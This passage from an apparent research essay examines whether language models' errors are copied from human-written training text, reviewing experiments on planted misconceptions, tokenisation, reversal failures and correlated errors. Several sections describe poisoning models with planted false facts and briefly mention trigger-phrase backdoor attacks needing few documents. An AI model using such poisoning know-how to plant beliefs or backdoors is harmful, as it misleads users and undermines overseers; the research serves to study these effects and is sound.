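Training a model on a known error avoids many of these problems, because the researcher decides what the training text contains. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with algebra in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*. They wrote a program that solves equations in one unknown and can apply any of about 20 mistakes that earlier studies had found in secondary-school pupils. For example, it can multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 6x + 4.

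They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions, 2,000 for each type of problem, until it got at least 90% of problems right. It then made the pupils' mistakes less than 5% of the time. This is only weak evidence that models do not develop such mistakes without copying them from humans, because a model this accurate makes few mistakes of any kind.

The researchers then trained copies of the model, each on 100 to 3,200 faulty solutions containing the same kind of mistake. Many copies learned their mistake after 400 to 800 examples. For example, the model added the number in front of a bracket instead of multiplying by it on 0.8% of the relevant problems after 100 examples and on 90% after 800. It needed only 100 examples to learn to conclude from 5x = 20 that x = 20. But even after 3,200 examples, it made the mistake of turning 2(3 × 4) into 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 only 9%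 of the time.

How easily a model learns a mistake from examples could help to identify the mistake's source. If the mistake is hard to learn, a few faulty solutions in the training text are unlikely to have caused it. The source is less clear if the model learns the mistake very quickly. It may do so because it was already close to making the mistake, in which case it might have made it without the examples.

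Training on faulty solutions also made the model worse at problems where the mistake did not apply. After the model learned to add instead of multiply, it got only 23% of all problems right. Mixing in one correct solution for every four faulty ones raised its accuracy to 87%, and the model still made the mistake when tested for it.

With equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions in the training data, the model made this mistake more than 90% of the time on the relevant problems, yet it got 91% of all problems right. The two figures must come from different prompts. The mistake applies to four of the 16 types of problem, so a model that made it 90% of the time on those could get at most about 78% of all problems right. The prompts presumably indicated which kind of solution to give. If so, the model had learned both the mistake and the correct rule, and the prompt determined which one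 it used.

### Planting false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, planted false facts instead of faulty rules. They further trained eight existing models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A matched control used the same text with the true capitals. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96% to 100% of direct tests.

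In two of the models, this preference also depended on frequency. Their text contained 465 true statements about each capital. When Tian and Rizoiu added 500 false ones, the models preferred the false capital in 55% of cases, and with 1,000 they did so in every case. The models' original training had also included many true statements about these capitals, but the 1,000 more recent false ones outweighed them. A frequency check that counts statements across the whole training text ignores when each one appeared in training.

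Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the false capitals affected a decision. Their game uses a board of eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is in a group of four of them, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the planted city on only 3% to 21% of boards for the models trained on falsehoods, compared with 0.3% to 7% for the controls. The rule can correct one wrong answer, which lowers these figures. But even on single questions that separated the true city from the planted one, the smallest model favoured the planted city only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

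Training on the planted falsehoods also caused errors that the falsehoods did not contain. Gemma-2-9B chose the correct city on 88% of boards after training on true text and 62% after training on false text. Of this 26-point fall, ten points went to the planted city and 16 to cities that nobody had named as the country's capital. This can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true city and others fit the planted one, so that a third city fits the whole set best. False training text may therefore cause a wrong answer that matches nothing in the text.

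Some of these extra errors may have occurred because the false capitals were new to the models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that teaching a model new facts can make it worse on facts it already knew. The existing control doesn't rule this out, because its true capitals were not new to the models. A control that taught the models new but true facts would show how much of the damage came from novelty rather than falsehood.

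### Rewording an error that a model is known to have copied

Researchers can also use these models to test rewording directly, because they know where the errors came from. Tian and Rizoiu gave three models 128 false statements about each of 12 capitals, then asked for the capital in different ways. The table shows how many of the 12 answers stated the planted falsehood.

| Model | Asked to name the city | Asked for a sentence |
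|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 | 11 |

The controls never produced the planted falsehood. Rewording removed the copied error in one model, made it more common in another and barely affected it in the third. Each result comes from a single training run, and Tian and Rizoiu decided part of the scoring after they saw the answers. Even so, the table suggests that whether an error survives rewording is not a reliable sign of whether a model copied it.

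Tian and Rizoiu report an even sharper contrast for Qwen2.5-1.5B in an appendix. The training text contained 800 false statements per country and no true ones, and the training penalised errors only on the answer words. The model gave the planted capital on all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. But it correctly answered 10 of 11 questions that reversed the relation and 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. Tian and Rizoiu caution that the run changed the training method, the number of false statements and the overlap with the test prompts all at once. The paper's main results exclude this run but include the game, which has matched controls and also shows a copied answer failing to carry over to other uses of the same fact.

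### A copied story with a different number

Real-world misinformation can change as a model learns it. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.8% of the training text.

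In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. An exact search for "13 people were arrested for arson" might find nothing, even though the model learned the claim from the posts.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages describing arson arrests led to the false claim in 58% of answers when they gave the number 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages describing charges never led to it. A search for this misconception should therefore look for the claim about arrests rather than the number.

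When Tian and Rizoiu asked for the number of charges, even models that had never seen the posts often answered 133. Without that control, this model-specific error would have looked like a copied one, a distorted memory of 183.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that errors in training text can be enough to make a model repeat them, but not how often this happens in the large models people use. In Tian and Rizoiu's main experiments with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the added text. A misconception on the web makes up a far smaller share of a large model's training text, which also contains many correct statements that contradict it.

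It is unclear whether the share or the number of false statements matters more. Tian and Rizoiu cite research on attacks that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. These attacks needed a nearly constant number of documents across the sizes of training text tested. If misconceptions worked the same way, a small share of false text could still affect a large model. But misconceptions face more competition from other text than rare trigger phrases do.

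The effect of model size is uncertain too. Among three Qwen models in the capitals game, training on false text increased choices of the planted city by 14 percentage points in the smallest and by 4 and 3 points in the larger two. Larger models may be less affected by false text, but the increase was 10 points in Gemma-2-9B, which is larger than all three. Krestnikov's models preferred correct solutions to random errors only at 86 million parameters, the largest size in that experiment, so a small model may be more susceptible to errors in its training data than a larger one.

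After pretraining, large models go through post-training, which can suppress misconceptions they learned earlier. A small model without this step may show what a large one learned from its training text, but not what the finished assistant will output.

Planting an error also does not show whether a model would have made the same mistake without the faulty examples. Testing this would require training two models from scratch, one on the full text and the other on the same text with every faulty fraction sum removed. If both made the mistake equally often, the faulty sums would not be the cause, but if only the model that had seen them made it, copying would be the better explanation. The experiment is practical with small models, although finding every faulty sum, including those written in words, would still be difficult.

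## Errors that people do not make

Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers often cannot search it for an error. They can instead look for wrong answers that no person would give, since a model cannot have learned an error from people who never make it. This argument can fail if people make the error more often than a small sample suggests, or if the training text contains the error even though nobody would make it on a test.

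### What zero out of 267 shows

Suppose 267 people answer a multiple-choice question, as many as took the relativity test, and none of them picks the option that a model picked. If p is the share of all such people who would pick it, the probability that nobody in the sample does so is (1 − p)²⁶⁷. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/267) ≈ 0.011

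The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same figure, so lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 people.

The limit is looser for the wrong-answer distribution. If 224 of the 267 people answered correctly, only 43 gave wrong answers, so the option could still account for up to 6.7% of people's errors.

By chance, no one in a sample will choose some of the wrong options. If a test has 70 wrong options that each attract 1% of people, a sample of 267 people would miss about five of them. A researcher who searches a whole test for unchosen options should check them again with new people.

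A model may also copy an error that only 1% of people make. If a million people have posted answers to one type of problem, 10,000 of those answers could contain the error. Sonkar and colleagues' model learned many mistakes from 400 to 800 examples, although these made up a far larger share of its training text.

The size of the gap between people and the model is better evidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 30 out of 30 runs, the true rate of that answer on that prompt is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. A model that matched the frequencies in people's answers would give an answer that 1% of people give about 1% of the time. Further training that favours likely answers would make that answer rarer.

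### Which people?

Adding numerators and denominators separately is a common mistake among ten-year-olds but presumably very rare among mathematicians. In a card task, one model mistook K for a vowel, which a literate adult would not do but a child learning the alphabet might.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. To rule out copying, researchers need to compare the model with the people who wrote its training text, including children, beginners and people typing in a hurry. To show that a model reasons differently from people, they need a group with similar knowledge and working conditions. A model that must answer immediately may be more like a person with two seconds to reply than one with pencil and paper.

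The difference between human and model errors is often one of degree. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes errors that models make because they lack a basic skill that people have from errors that resemble human biases. One of its examples of a missing skill is working memory. Earlier information interferes with recalling later updates in both people and models, but much more in models.

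### Letters and tokens

Models receive text as tokens, so they have no direct access to the letters inside a token. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters could count the characters in a string. Without written reasoning or worked examples, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of words that took six or more. With written reasoning, the corresponding figures were 100% and 75%.

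Longer words usually take more tokens, so length alone could explain this fall. Larni and colleagues therefore tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. A token holds an average of 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string, so the model receives the random string in smaller pieces. English and random text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons across the benchmark's six tasks, and random text was easier in 23 of those. This supports the token explanation, although most comparisons showed no clear difference and no people took the test.

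Tokens do not explain every counting error. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted random strings more accurately than items with about a quarter as many tokens. For lists of 11 multi-word items, Qwen 32B answered 12 in 85% of cases, and it tended to give even numbers for other odd-length lists too. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models, when asked how often a letter occurs in a word, nearly always gave the same number, usually 1. A person's miscounts would normally depend on the word.

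A token can also be so rare in the training text that a model hardly learns what it stands for. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's models could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token. One model wrote "distribute" instead. OpenAI's later models divide text differently, so this example no longer applies to them.

The most famous letter-counting failure, the number of Rs in "strawberry", is also out of date. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 counted the Rs correctly but still made mistakes on variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra R. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often the models failed. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself.

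### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to name Bob's wife, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on facts in one direction, and it almost never answered the reversed questions correctly. Changing the mix of training examples raised its success rate to 50%.

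The model might not have learned that "husband" and "wife" are inverse relations, or it might have learned this but be unable to retrieve the fact in reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. After training on 10,000 families described in varied wording, a model given "A is the father of B" completed "B is the son of" correctly 95% of the time, even with names it had never seen, so it had learned the relation. But accuracy dropped sharply when the question required recalling a memorised fact in the opposite order from the training text. Diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, did not have this problem.

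Training can reduce the failure on reversed questions without leading the model to store both directions as one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that could answer reversed questions after a different kind of training. The models' internal activity was consistent with a separate entry for each direction.

People's recall also depends on order. Someone who knows a song may easily continue from a given line but struggle to recall the line before it. But an adult who remembers a simple fact about a marriage in one direction will rarely fail to recall it in the other.

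Zhu's and Ma's results come from small models, so they cannot show how often current large models fail in this way. The training data of large models usually contains well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the weakness. The weakness is most likely to remain for obscure facts that writers nearly always state in the same order.

The reversal curse can also hide copying. A researcher who asked Tian and Rizoiu's small Qwen model only reversed questions would have seen almost no sign of the false capitals it had learned from its training text.

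### Pictures that need more than a glance

GPT-5.2's misreading of the drone picture was one example of a more general weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 85 pictures that people cannot usually solve at a glance. One task is to follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it, and another is to count the shapes that match a template.

Among models that answered without tools, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. Models that could write and run their own image-processing programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%. Leading models had this weakness as recently as July 2026.

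Zhang and colleagues describe typical model mistakes, such as counting five or six of ten objects and stopping, or guessing where a path ends without following it. The large gap in accuracy is convincing, but the study has too little human data to show that people never give the same wrong answers. The three participants made only ten errors between them, and even if all three got a picture right, the true human error rate for that picture could still be as high as 63%.

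### Explaining a concept but not applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure with ordinary text. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

Their argument starts with how exams work. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If F is the set of interpretations that people hold, a few well-chosen questions, S, can show whether a person understands:

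if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model that interprets the concept in a way no person would can answer all of those questions correctly and still get other examples wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

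"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% each of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and the tasks that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether an example was valid, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

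It is less clear whether people would also define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that they would not, and give examples of mistakes that they consider implausible for a person, but they did not test people who had defined the concepts correctly on the same tasks. Students often memorise a definition that they cannot use. Some of the psychology questions asked whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and a person who can define the bias might still disagree with the experts who labelled the posts.

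A second experiment offers a better clue to where the errors come from. Models produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its earlier work about 32% of the time. A person who thought that haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern would write one that way and later judge it correct, and a model that had copied this misconception should do the same. Frequent contradictions therefore suggest that the model has no stable wrong rule, copied or otherwise. The model may well have copied the correct definition, since textbooks and websites state it many times.

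The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The contradiction rate varied widely even among the models tested. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself in only about 1.5% of cases.

### Failing the easy questions

If a model's errors resembled people's, it should rarely fail questions that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transforming information such as lists and schedules. They estimated each question's difficulty from how often people expected an average person to fail it.

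Models failed more often on questions that people find harder, so this difficulty was a useful guide to their errors. But they also failed some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, although on science it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Some of the questions classed as "easy" were hard for people. All three geography questions that Zhou and colleagues print as examples have an expected failure rate above 90%. One asks for the most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto. Most participants were not experts, and the study included no models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

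The later evidence is mixed in quality. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, but these were anecdotes. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions that its designers thought trivially easy. In every run, all eight models failed the same three questions and answered the same ten others correctly. The designers acknowledge that they did not formally test people, so the questions that every model failed might also mislead some people. The picture tests are stronger evidence because people took them and did well.

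### When models share an error

If several models give the same wrong answer and people do not, a likely cause is something the models share. They may have trained on the same text or learned from text another model wrote, or they may share a design feature, such as how they split words.

Models agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports this pattern in two sets of results. Among 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. In the larger set, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

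More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for developer and, in the larger set, architecture. These models may have shared more training text, or they may have made fewer random errors, as the larger models did in Liu and colleagues' study.

The chance baseline needs to be chosen carefully when many models answer the same question. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) asked 14 models to match short stories with proverbs in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic. For each question, they calculated the share of wrong models that chose the most popular distractor and compared it with 0.33, the share each of the three distractors would get if wrong answers were spread evenly.

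But random guesses also cluster by chance. If four models choose at random among three distractors, at least two must choose the same one, and the most popular distractor will get 59% of their answers on average. The chance level in the table is an estimate based on the average number of models that were wrong.

| Language | Wrong models per question, of 14 | Share choosing the most popular distractor | Approximate share if they guessed |
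|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.4 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 4.4 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Amharic | 9.8 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The estimates are probably slightly low, because the number of wrong models varies between questions and small groups agree more easily by chance. Only the Arabic result is clearly above guessing. In Amharic, several models also favoured particular answer letters, which could produce agreement unrelated to proverbs.

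*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) uses a more suitable baseline. All 37 models in the study failed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong options, so random guessing among them would put about 23% of the models on the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across these questions. When all 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key itself may be wrong.

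*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement makes majority voting less useful. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive wrong option. Law students might find the same option attractive, so agreement between models can't show that an error is model-specific without human answers to the same questions.

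Comparing groups of models can narrow down the cause of an error that people do not make. If the error comes from how models split words into tokens, it should be rarer in models that split them differently. If it comes from one model's output, it should be common in models trained on that output and rare in older models. If it appears in models with different designs and developers, shared training text is a better explanation, especially if a search finds the error in that text.

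### If people had the same input

One objection to these comparisons is that people and models do not receive the same input. Someone who received a word as a few code numbers, each standing for a group of letters, would also struggle to count its letters. A person who saw a tangled rope for half a second might also guess where it ends. The errors might then show only that models work under worse conditions.

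This is a good objection to the claim that models reason differently from people. It is a weaker objection to calling the errors model-specific, because that term covers errors that come from a model's design, including the form in which it receives text and pictures. A model can make such errors without copying a human mistake.

Poor access also leaves some of these errors unexplained. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that splitting a word into tokens need not lose any information about its letters. A letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the tokens. For D/EEP/SEE/K, the number of Es is 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. A model could in principle learn the letters in every token and add up the counts. The form of the input also does not explain why a model would answer 12 for a list of 11 items.

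Researchers could test the objection by giving people similarly limited input, for example by showing them the pictures briefly or replacing groups of letters with codes they have learned. If people then gave the same wrong answers as models, the limited input would be enough to explain the errors. Different wrong answers would mean that something else about the model was involved.

### Jokes and typing errors

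An error that people rarely make on tests can still come from human writing. Probably few adults, if any, would answer 5 if a test asked for the sum of 2 and 2. But many people have written "2 + 2 = 5" as an allusion to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the state can demand that its citizens believe it, so a model that answers 5 might have learned it from people.

Typing errors can have the same effect. Suppose the author of a worksheet means to write 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 but types 7/21, and hundreds of websites copy the worksheet. Pupils are unlikely to reach 7/21 by a faulty method, so a model that memorised the line would make an imitative error that looks model-specific.

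Comparing models with people who take a test cannot detect these cases, because people write jokes and typing errors without believing them. A search of the training text could find them. If no search is possible, changing the numbers in the problem can help show whether the error was copied. A model that had memorised the worksheet is unlikely to swap the last two digits of the answer to 2/5 + 1/6, while a model with a general tendency to swap digits might give 17/03 instead of 17/30.
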